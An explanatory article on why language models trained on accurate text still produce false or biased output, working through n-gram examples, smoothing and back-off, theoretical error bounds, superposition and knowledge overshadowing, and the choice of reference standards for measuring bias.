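# How language models trained on true text produce false or biased outputs

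## What does a language model learn from text, and when is its output false or biased?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to do this from billions or trillions of words of web pages, books and articles. Much of what they write is correct, but they also produce false statements, such as a wrong date of birth or the title of a dissertation that nobody wrote, and one-sided descriptions of groups of people.

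The web contains errors and prejudice, and a language model trained to imitate text from the web reproduces some of both. But a model can also produce falsehoods when every sentence in its training text is true, and it can give a slanted picture when that text is accurate but selective.

### Predicting the next word

A model's context is the words it takes into account when it makes a prediction. For each word w that could come next, the model computes p(w | context), the conditional probability of w given the context. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives a toy example with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and only four possible next words. The model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real models have a far larger vocabulary, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the principle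 is the same.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A language model answers a question by the same calculation. If the context ends with the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely next word. Once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" is even more likely to come next. The model never looks up the author in a table of facts.

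Training consists of making such predictions on existing text and correcting them. At each position the model assigns probabilities to all possible next words, and the training program checks how much probability went to the word that really came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If "all" was the right word and the model gave it 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (with natural logarithms); had the model given it only 0.08, the loss would be 2.53. Averaged over a text with T predictions, the loss is

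L = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁ … wₜ)

The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make L smaller. It repeats this over the whole body of text, or corpus.

This procedure favours a model whose probabilities match the conditional frequencies in the corpus, meaning each word's share of all the continuations of a given context. Suppose a context occurs 1,000 times, followed by "he" 700 times and "she" 300 times. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each word has an average loss of 0.69, and one that assigns 0.9 to "he" and 0.1 to "she" has an average loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model assigns 0.7 to "he" and 0.3 to "she".

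The loss therefore pushes a model to reproduce the patterns in its training text, whatever those patterns reflect. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin explain that from "The square root of 4 is 2" a model could learn some arithmetic, and that from enough repetition of "The professor said that he" it could learn to associate professors with men. The loss treats both examples the same way because it has no term for truth. They also write that the training algorithms have no way to enforce that the generated text is correct.

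The example of 1,000 occurrences is easier than the usual case, because most long contexts occur once or never and so leave no frequency to match. A model has to estimate the next word from similar contexts instead, and much of its false or biased output comes from these estimates.

### From probabilities to text

Generating text requires a rule for choosing each word from the model's probabilities. The program adds the chosen word to the context, computes new probabilities and chooses again.

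Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next word, so the same context always produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe this text as generic and often repetitive. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, which makes the text more varied. Each odd word is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that sampling picks one fairly often.

A setting called temperature, written τ, moves between these extremes. The model first computes a score u(w) for each word, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

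p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σᵥ exp(u(v)/τ)

where the sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. In the four-word example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. At τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

None of these rules checks whether a continuation is true. Low temperature makes low-probability errors rarer, but if the most probable answer is wrong, greedy decoding produces it every time. Greedy decoding also distorts frequencies. A model that learned the 70-to-30 split above perfectly will write "he" 100% of the time.

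### Base models and assistants

A base model has been trained only to predict the next word. It continues text and has had no special training in answering people. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into instruction tuning and preference alignment. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with suitable responses, still using the cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, people usually mark one of two responses as better, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind through reinforcement learning or other reward-based methods.

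The difference between base and post-trained models matters when interpreting the evidence. Much of the theory about errors from true text concerns base models, because it starts from the goal of matching the text. The public mostly uses post-trained models, which developers have also rewarded for helpfulness and high test scores.

### When output is false

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce. In the research paper behind that definition, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

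Researchers commonly call hallucinations intrinsic if they contradict the prompt and extrinsic if they contradict the training data or the world. The birthday errors are extrinsic. Kalai and colleagues tested an intrinsic case by asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one D.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed, and not everyone uses it this way. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover factual error in general. The same answer can be a hallucination in one sense and not in another. For example, if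 a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model asked where Holmes lives might reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone testing general knowledge would call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim about hallucination needs to state what reference defines the truth and which source prevails when sources conflict.

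*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that contradicts the prompt or the training text. For example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but it agrees with the training text, so *HalluLens* classifies it as a factuality failure rather than a hallucination.

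The dispute over how to define hallucination matters little when the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues observe that a corpus containing only true statements cannot support a false one, so a false statement is a hallucination whether the term means a false output or one the training text doesn't support. Facts that change over time are the exception, and the theory excludes them by treating each statement as permanently true or false.

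### When output is biased

A single sentence can be false, but bias appears only as a pattern across many outputs. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in language models, defines bias as a systematic, non-random deviation of outputs from a reference distribution. Randomly wrong birthdays are errors but not bias by this definition. A series of accurate statements can still be biased if their selection favors one side.

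Whether an output is biased, and by how much, depends on the reference it is compared with. The reference may be the training text, the world or a norm, meaning a standard of how things ought to be. In an invented example, women are 88% of the nurses in a country and 93% of the nurses mentioned in the training text, and a model asked for stories about nurses makes 99% of them women. That share is 6 percentage points above the training text, 11 above the world and 49 above a norm of equal representation. If developers reduce it to 88%, the output matches the world, but it is 5 points below the training text and still 38 above the norm.

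For image generators, *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines the bias of the data for some attribute as P(data) − P(ideal), where P is the attribute's share, and the bias of the generated pictures as P(generated) − P(ideal). Subtracting the first from the second leaves P(generated) − P(data), the part that the data did not already contain. This difference is useful for finding out what learning adds to an accurate corpus, but it is hard to obtain for large language models because it requires access to the training text.

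Most published measurements therefore compare a model's output with the real world or with an ideal. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) describe how this choice can change whether a prediction counts as biased. If a model predicts lower educational attainment for people from developing countries, and statistics support the prediction, it is unbiased by the real-world standard but biased by the ideal one. They note that machine learning research generally prefers the ideal standard, on the grounds that people deserve equal treatment whatever their group, but they prefer the real-world standard for states. In one test, they had models vote as permanent members of the UN Security Council on 66 failed draft resolutions and compared the answers with the recorded votes. Across their five tests, four models placed the United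 States, Britain and France closer to the supportive side than the baselines warranted, and China and Russia closer to the opposing side.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) compares profiles of people invented by four models from 2024 with population figures. Given only a first name that suggested a gender, GPT-4o mini made 499 of 500 men and all 500 women liberal. Llama 3.1 70B also made nearly everyone liberal when the prompt stated a gender or an ethnic group, but it made everyone conservative when the prompt specified a Baby Boomer. No real population is so uniform. The study cannot identify the cause, since the training text, the learning, the decoding and the post-training could each have contributed. Wang and colleagues also caution that matching the population is not necessarily desirable, because its figures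 may themselves reflect injustice.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that more than half did not specify whether they were meant to describe the world or to apply a norm. A score from such a test is hard to interpret because a model could lose points for being accurate.

### Why theorists assume a corpus without errors

Real training text contains many falsehoods, and models copy some of them. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions about popular misconceptions, made testing for this standard practice. The test is now outdated. Bang and colleagues report that its questions have entered training data and that some of its official answers are wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has also made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

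To study errors that don't come from false data, theorists assume that every statement in the training text is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) divides plausible texts into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and assumes that the source of the training text has zero probability of producing anything in E, or p(E) = 0. An earlier theoretical paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), starts from the same assumption. Text from the web does contain falsehoods, but adding them to the training text should, if anything, raise the error rate, so the results also bear on ordinary models.

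Training only on true text rules out some causes of false output, but not all. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traced models' false claims back to their training data, sorts errors by what that data contained: the correct fact; an incorrect fact or one taken out of context; or neither a correct nor an incorrect version. An error-free corpus contains no incorrect facts, but a model can still make mistakes about things that the text stated correctly or never mentioned. It can also take facts out of context, since a sentence can be true in its document and false on its own. An error-free corpus can also be incomplete or unrepresentative, for example if it reports plane crashes accurately but omits safe landings.

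Still, training on true text does not force a model to produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never state a falsehood if it reproduced a random training document or always output "I don't know". Both models would be useless for predicting language. The first assigns probability zero to every sentence outside its corpus, including true ones, so its loss on a new true sentence is −log 0, which is infinite. A model that matched the source of the text perfectly would avoid both falsehood and infinite loss, but it would need an impracticably large amount of training data. With the data that exist, a model can predict new text only by generalising, which means giving some probability to sentences that resemble those in the corpus but don't appear there, and some of those sentences are false.

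## How does a model that only counts word sequences turn true sentences into false ones?

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it, using only counts of word sequences in its training text. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one previous word, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. Engineers relied on such models for speech recognition and machine translation for decades before neural networks replaced them. They are too weak to run a chatbot, but simple enough for a reader to trace a false sentence back to the counts that produced it. Researchers still use them for this reason, as Miao and Kearns did in their 2025 experiments on hallucination with bigram models.

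### Three true sentences

Take a training corpus of three sentences, all of them true:

- Rome is in Italy.
- Milan is in Italy.
- Paris is in France.

A bigram model of this corpus is a small table of word-pair frequencies. Training it means counting how often each word follows another, then dividing by the number of times the earlier word occurs. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that each sentence also needs a marker at its start and end, so that the model can record how often each word begins or ends a sentence.

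| Context | Next word and count | Conditional frequency |
|---|---|---|
| start of sentence | Rome 1, Milan 1, Paris 1 | 1/3 each |
| Rome, Milan or Paris | is 1 (for each city) | 1 |
| is | in 3 | 1 |
| in | Italy 2, France 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Italy | end of sentence 2 | 1 |
| France | end of sentence 1 | 1 |

No other bigram model gives these three sentences a higher probability, so by the standard of the training loss this one is perfect. The probability that it generates a given sentence is the product of the conditional frequencies along the way:

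p(Paris is in Italy) = 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 2/9

The model can generate six sentences, and three of them are false.

| Sentence | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | 2/9 | yes |
| Milan is in Italy | 2/9 | yes |
| Paris is in France | 1/9 | yes |
| Paris is in Italy | 2/9 | no |
| Rome is in France | 1/9 | no |
| Milan is in France | 1/9 | no |

When the model samples, 4/9 (44%) of the sentences it writes are false. This happens because it uses only the word "in" to pick the last word, and "in" is the same for every city. Each pair of neighbouring words in "Paris is in Italy" comes from a true sentence, but the city and the country come from different ones.

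Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, completes "Rome is in", "Milan is in" and "Paris is in" with "Italy". This is always right for Rome and Milan but always wrong for Paris, which sampling got right one time in three. If a user asks about the three cities equally often, greedy decoding lowers the error rate from 4/9 to 1/3, but all the remaining errors are about Paris.

Suppose a bigram model gives Italy a probability of q after "in". It is then wrong about Rome and Milan with probability 1 − q and about Paris with probability q, so its average error rate is (2 − q)/3. The lowest error rate any bigram model can reach is therefore 1/3, at q = 1, but that model would have an infinite loss on the true sentence about Paris. Minimising the loss gives q = 2/3 and a higher error rate of 4/9.

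It would be wrong to conclude that joining pieces of different sentences is a defect that a better model would avoid altogether. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, train a bigram model on "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". They calculate that it gives "John read a book", which is not in the corpus, a probability of about 0.06:

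1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/18

That sentence is true, since *Moby Dick* is a book, and the model derived it by combining parts of the corpus. But the same counts also give "John read a book by Cher" a probability of 1/18, and that sentence is false if *Moby Dick* is the only thing John has read. Nothing in the counts distinguishes the useful generalisation from the error.

### From Pushkin to speech recognition

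The mathematics behind these models is older than computers. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and calculated how the chance of a vowel depended on the one or two letters before it. Link writes in *Traces of the Mouth* that Markov mainly wanted data to test his theory of events that depend on one another, and that he did not comment further on what his findings meant.

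Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, applied the idea to words. To generate text whose word pairs occur about as often as they do in English, he opened a book at random and wrote down a word. He then opened it at another page, read until he found that word again, and wrote down the word after it. He repeated this with each new word. This procedure samples from a bigram model, using the book in place of a table of word-pair counts. Part of the result reads "attack on an English writer that the character of this".

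Shannon observed that his samples had reasonably good structure over about twice the range his method considered. Using only word pairs, it produced runs of four or more words that would fit into an ordinary sentence. This helps explain why such models make plausible errors. Their text can be fluent over a longer span than the context used to choose each word, so they can produce a grammatical but false sentence such as "Paris is in Italy". Shannon stopped at pairs because going further by hand would have taken enormous labour. He also set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, since a telephone line has to carry false messages as well as true ones.

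In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that models of this type could never be a complete account of human grammar, and according to Jurafsky and Martin many linguists then ignored statistical modelling for decades. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University revived it in the 1970s for speech recognition. A speech recogniser compares candidate sentences by how well each fits the sound and how probable its wording is. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, but the language model gives the first a higher probability.

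When a model is used to transcribe speech, it hardly matters that it can't distinguish true sentences from false ones. If a speaker says that Paris is in Italy, the correct transcription is "Paris is in Italy." The speaker supplies the content, and the model only helps choose among possible transcriptions. The same counts produce falsehoods when a program uses them to decide what to write.

### A longer context and its price

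Giving the model more context can fix its errors about the three cities. A trigram model still fails because the two words before the country are "is in" in all three sentences. A 4-gram model uses the previous three words, which are "Rome is in", "Milan is in" or "Paris is in". Each has only one continuation in the corpus, so the model always names the right country, but it can produce only the three training sentences.

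The repair depends on the wording. In "Paris is a city in France", the 4-gram model predicts the country from only the three words before it, "a city in", which again leave out "Paris". A 6-gram model would include "Paris", but a longer description of the city would put the name too far back for that model too.

Longer contexts generally predict text better. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on other text from the same newspaper. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109.

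Longer contexts are a problem because the number of possible ones multiplies with every added word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000² = 2.5 billion two-word contexts and 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word contexts. A corpus of five trillion words could contain at most 4% of the three-word contexts, and only if none occurred twice. Most of the missing ones are strings that nobody would write, such as "the of the", but many are ordinary English.

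Shakespeare's works show how few of the possible word sequences a corpus contains. They have 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different, which makes 844 million possible pairs. The works can contain no more than about 0.1% of these. For four-word sequences, there are 7 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. Jurafsky and Martin generated text from a 4-gram model of Shakespeare and got the sentence "It cannot be but so", which appears in *King John*. Only six continuations follow "It cannot be" in the corpus, and one of them is a full stop. Such a model therefore mostly copies when a long context occurs in its corpus, and it has no counts for the far larger number of contexts that never occur.

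Storage is no longer much of a problem. The infini-gram project (2024) counts n-grams of any length in a corpus of five trillion tokens by searching an index of the text on request, so it doesn't need a table of every sequence. But the index still can't provide counts for sequences that nobody has written.

### Smoothing and back-off

If the 4-gram model of the three cities is given the words "Lyon is in", it cannot predict the next word, because the corpus never mentions Lyon and the frequency of any next word is 0 divided by 0. If the corpus contains the context but never follows it with a particular word, the model gives that word a probability of zero, and every sentence containing the sequence also gets zero. Chen and Goodman explain that engineers could not accept this because a speech recogniser multiplies a sentence's probability by its fit to the sound, so a sentence with probability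 zero can never be chosen, however clearly the speaker pronounced it.

Smoothing methods take some probability away from sequences in the corpus and give it to sequences that are missing from it. The simplest method adds one to every count, which can change the estimates a lot. In a collection of 9,332 questions about restaurants in Berkeley, "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927, a frequency of 0.66. Adding one to the count of each of the 1,446 vocabulary words that could follow "want" lowers the estimate to 609/2,373, or 0.26.

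Adding one also treats all missing sequences alike, so "France", "Italy" and "is" would be equally likely after "Lyon is in". A better guess would use the fact that names of countries often follow "is in". Back-off does this by using a shorter context when the longer one has no counts.

Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component*, worked out a four-step version of this for IBM's speech recognisers.

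1. Count all sequences in the corpus, long and short.
2. Lower the small counts. The starting point is a formula by Alan Turing, which replaces a count of r by r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁/nᵣ, where nᵣ is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times. If 1,000 sequences occur once and 300 occur twice, a count of 1 becomes 2 × 300/1,000 = 0.6. Katz leaves counts above about five alone, because he considers them reliable, and adjusts the smaller ones to fit.
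3. Give the probability freed in this way to the words that never followed the context, in proportion to their probability after the next shorter context.
4. If the context itself never occurred, use the probabilities of the shorter context unchanged. If that one never occurred either, shorten it again.

Step 2 frees a total probability of n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of sequences that occur once and N is the number of all sequences in the text. This is Turing's estimate of the chance that the next sequence will be new. The same estimate, applied to facts instead of word sequences, is part of the theory of why models invent birthdays.

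The context "Lyon is in" never occurred, so in step 4 the model drops "Lyon" and uses the frequencies after "is in", which are 2/3 for Italy and 1/3 for France. (The lowered counts would change these numbers a little.) The model can now complete the sentence about Lyon, but two times out of three it answers "Italy", the same false answer the bigram model gave for Paris. With greedy decoding, it answers "Italy" every time.

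The error can occur even for Paris, whose correct country is in the model's counts. If step 2 lowers a count of 1 to 0.6, and we leave the shorter contexts unchanged to keep the arithmetic simple, France keeps a probability of 0.6 after "Paris is in". The remaining 0.4 goes to words that follow "is in" elsewhere but never follow "Paris is in". In this tiny corpus, Italy is the only such word, so it gets the full 0.4. In a larger corpus, many other words would follow "is in" and Italy would get only part of the 0.4, but the smoothed model would still give some probability to the false statement that Paris is in Italy.

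Smoothing therefore works as intended for prediction, but it also produces falsehoods. Katz reports that deleting every sequence that occurs only once did not affect his model's performance and saved a great deal of space, so his group did this in the version for personal computers. In the city corpus, each four-word sequence that links a city to its country occurs once. Deleting these sequences would leave the model to predict every city's country from "is in" alone, which would undo the repair. Perplexity, the measure Katz used, is an average over all the words of a text, and few of those words state facts that the corpus mentions only once.

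*Improved backing-off for M-gram language modeling* (Kneser and Ney, 1995) addresses another weakness of back-off by proposing special probabilities for use only when the model backs off. Chen and Goodman illustrate the weakness with the word "Francisco". If it is very common in a corpus, ordinary back-off makes it a likely word after a context that has no counts. Yet it follows only "San" and should be unlikely anywhere else. The Kneser-Ney method therefore counts how many different words come before a word, rather than how often the word occurs, so "Francisco" gets a count of 1 however often it occurs.

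In the cities example, Kneser-Ney counts how many different words precede "is in Italy" and "is in France". Rome and Milan precede the first and only Paris precedes the second, so the probabilities after "Lyon is in" remain 2/3 for Italy and 1/3 for France. The method does help if the corpus is repetitive. With 100 copies of "Rome is in Italy" and one of each other sentence, ordinary frequencies after "is in" would give odds of 101 to 1 for Italy over France, while Kneser-Ney would still give 2 to 1. It removes the effect of repetition, but a corpus that names more Italian cities than French ones still makes "Italy" more likely than "France" after "Lyon is in".

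In Chen and Goodman's comparison of smoothing methods, a modified version of Kneser-Ney gave the best next-word predictions throughout, and better smoothing reduced a speech recogniser's errors by up to one percentage point. But none of these methods can get both Lyon and Turin right from the three sentences, because each method gives both cities the same probabilities. Adding sentences about other French cities until France became the more probable answer would correct Lyon but make Turin wrong.

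### When more text does not help

More text would eventually fix the Lyon error, because the corpus would come to include "Lyon is in France" and the 4-gram model could count it. Other errors would remain however much text was added. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should be completed with "her mind" and "his mind". They prove that if the two prompts are equally common, any trigram model is wrong at least half the time.

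A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts. It therefore gives "her" the same probability q after both, and "his" a probability of at most 1 − q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the "She" prompt and at least q after the "He" prompt, so its average error rate across the two prompts is at least (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2.

This argument holds for a corpus of any size. A trigram model trained on a billion correct examples of each sentence would still do no better than a coin toss.

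Kalai and colleagues derive the result from a more general one, for prompts that have exactly one right answer and at least C possible answers:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here "opt" is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type can reach on an easier task, telling right answers from wrong ones. Half of the examples are right and half are wrong, and the model accepts every answer whose probability is above some threshold. A trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after "She" and "He", so no threshold can separate the right use from the wrong one, and opt is 1/2. With C = 2, the formula gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The general result applies to any type of model, so we can also ask which distinctions a neural network cannot draw.

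The figure of one half is a worst case and a poor guide to how often trigram models err in general, since the example uses two equally common prompts that such a model can't tell apart. If the rarer prompt has a share m, a model that matches the frequencies in its corpus is wrong 2m(1 − m) of the time, and greedy decoding is wrong m of the time. For the three cities m is 1/3, which gives the 4/9 and 1/3 found above. If m is 1%, the error rates are only about 2% and 1%, but with greedy decoding all the errors fall on the rarer prompt, which the model gets wrong every time.

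The Lyon and "She/He" examples show two different faults. The "She/He" sentences need a longer context, because the current one is too short to contain the word that decides the answer. In the Lyon example the context is long enough but doesn't appear in the corpus, so the model needs more text. Lengthening an n-gram model's context, however, makes the shortage of data worse. To connect "her" with "She", the model needs the eight words before "her", and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3.9 × 10³⁷ contexts of that length. Replacing "completely" with "quite" produces a new context, for which the counts of the old one are useless. Kalai and colleagues note that the amount of data required grows exponentially with n.

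Back-off links the two faults by turning a lack of data into a context that is too short. When data is missing, it shortens the context until there are counts, starting with the word furthest from the one being predicted. In "Lyon is in", it drops "Lyon" first, which is the only word that matters.

Both faults arise because an n-gram model matches exact strings. Adding the true sentence "Lyon is a French city" to the corpus doesn't change the model's prediction after "Lyon is in", because that prediction doesn't use the counts for "Lyon is a". As Jurafsky and Martin point out, n-gram models can't apply anything from their training text to new text unless the words are identical. Neural networks can, because they represent words that occur in similar contexts by similar numbers, and they can use contexts of many thousands of words without storing a count for each context. A network can therefore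 learn from "Lyon is a French city" how to complete "Lyon is in". The same sharing between similar cases also allows a common case to override a rare one, even when the rare case's wording is in the network's input. Researchers call this error overshadowing.

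## Why do large neural networks mix up true facts that they have seen?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token in its context into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much information each position takes from earlier positions. Unlike a back-off model, a transformer always has "Lyon" in its input when it completes "Lyon is in". But it can still answer "Italy" if "Lyon" has too little influence on the prediction.

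A transformer uses the same weights in every context. When training adjusts them on a sentence about Rome, the model's predictions for similar sentences also shift a little. This lets the model generalise across different wordings, but it also means that many sentences about Italian cities can outweigh one about a French city.

### Facts in shared weights

A network has to share its weights among facts because its training text is far larger than the network. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Olmo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights trained on about three trillion tokens. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a network can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, Olmo-7B could store 14 billion bits, or about 0.005 bits per training token. It cannot memorise what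 follows every context, so it has to rely on parts of contexts that recur.

Smith and colleagues describe what sharing does to individual facts. Suppose a network represents each fact by a direction in a space of N dimensions. No more than N directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network with more facts than dimensions must let some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network retrieves fact i, with vector vᵢ, it gets

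rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ measures the overlap of two vectors and the sum runs over all other facts j. The first term is the fact itself and the sum is interference. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Smith and colleagues assume that a fact's signal grows with its frequency in the training text and that the network recalls the fact if the signal exceeds this overlap. A fact with a signal of 0.05 would then be lost in the smaller space but not in the larger one.

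To test the idea of overlapping facts, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They checked the references against databases and scored them from 0 to 1. For 16 open models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families, and a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08. These results fit the idea but don't prove it. Smith and colleagues call their formula "superposition-inspired" and acknowledge that the data don't rule out other formulas.

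### What n-gram rules can predict

If a transformer relies on parts of its context, counts of what followed those parts in the training text should predict much of its output. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this on a 160-million-weight network trained on simple children's stories. His rules keep, drop or replace each of the last few tokens. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed that exact phrase. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third accepts any word in place of "tired".

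For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. With up to seven tokens of context, the rule's most likely next token matched the network's 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. In a similar test with a larger network trained on Wikipedia, they matched 68% of the time. These figures favor the rules, because Nguyen chose among hundreds of them after seeing the network's prediction. A single back-off rule fixed in advance matched the network on 56.7% of the tokens in the stories. Nguyen calls his rules a description of the network's output, not an explanation.

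One of his examples shows how a network can lose a detail. A story contained the words "Roxy loved to climb", but after "Roxy loved to" the network predicted "play". The closest rule, which applied to any sentence beginning with one word followed by "loved to", made the same prediction. Both gave the usual continuation for a character in a children's story.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots, taken during training, of networks with 14 million to 12 billion weights. It predicted the probability that a network gave to a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. After the first few steps of training, these quantities always explained at least half of the variation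 in the probabilities, and early in training they explained up to 98%. The networks' predictions first matched the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. The predictions of larger networks moved further away from the frequencies of short sequences. But even late in training, the networks gave common words more probability than the frequencies of longer sequences justified.

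Other work suggests that larger networks depend less on such counts. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that the correlation with 5-gram estimates was 0.57 for a network with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. None of this work measures factual errors directly. Michaelov and colleagues excluded sentences with capitalised words after the first, which removes most names of people and places.

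A transformer does not simply contain an n-gram table. In principle it can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than counting-based methods did. A network's advantage over counting comes from regularities that many contexts share, so it is smaller where each context has its own arbitrary continuation. Many facts are arbitrary in this way, such as who directed a film or where an athlete was born.

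### Overshadowing

In what Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call knowledge overshadowing, a common case suppresses a rarer one with similar wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives the example of the model Qwen, which named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. Bengio would have been a good answer if the question had not included the word "African".

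They divide each prompt into a part that the two cases share and a part that distinguishes them. In true text, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The shared part, X_share, is "Happy". The distinguishing parts are x_a = "New" for the common case and x_b = "Groundhog" for the rare one, and the right answers are Y_a = "Year" and Y_b = "Day". A network that has learned both cases gives "Day" a high probability after "Happy Groundhog". Under overshadowing, this prediction collapses towards the answer that the shared part alone would suggest:

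P(Y_b | X_share, x_b) → P(Y_a | X_share)

The network then writes "Happy Groundhog Year", as if "Groundhog" were missing from the prompt. Like the bigram model's false sentences, this phrase is made entirely of pieces from true text.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect by two probabilities. The recall rate, RR = P(Y_a | X_share, x_a), is how often the network gives the common answer where it is right. The hallucination rate, HR = P(Y_a | X_share, x_b), is how often it gives the same answer where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

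R = HR/RR

If a network writes "Year" 90% of the time after "Happy New" and 45% of the time after "Happy Groundhog", R is 0.5. Dividing by RR, here 90%, accounts for networks that have not yet learned the common case. R is 0 for a network that never confuses the cases and 1 for one whose output doesn't depend on the distinguishing part. The bigram model of the three cities has an R of 1 because it gives "Italy" a probability of 2/3 after each city.

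Real text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count them all, so Zhang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. They could then set exactly how many common statements competed with each rare one, and no statement in the training data was false. They varied three quantities, one at a time:

- The relative popularity P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2:1 to 100:1.
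- The relative length L is the length of the shared and distinguishing parts together, divided by the length of the distinguishing part. It ranged from 1:1 to 100:1.
- The model size S is the number of weights. It ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

In each case, R rose in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

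The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Under this log-linear law, multiplying the popularity ratio by a given factor adds a fixed amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The lines cannot rise forever, because HR is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

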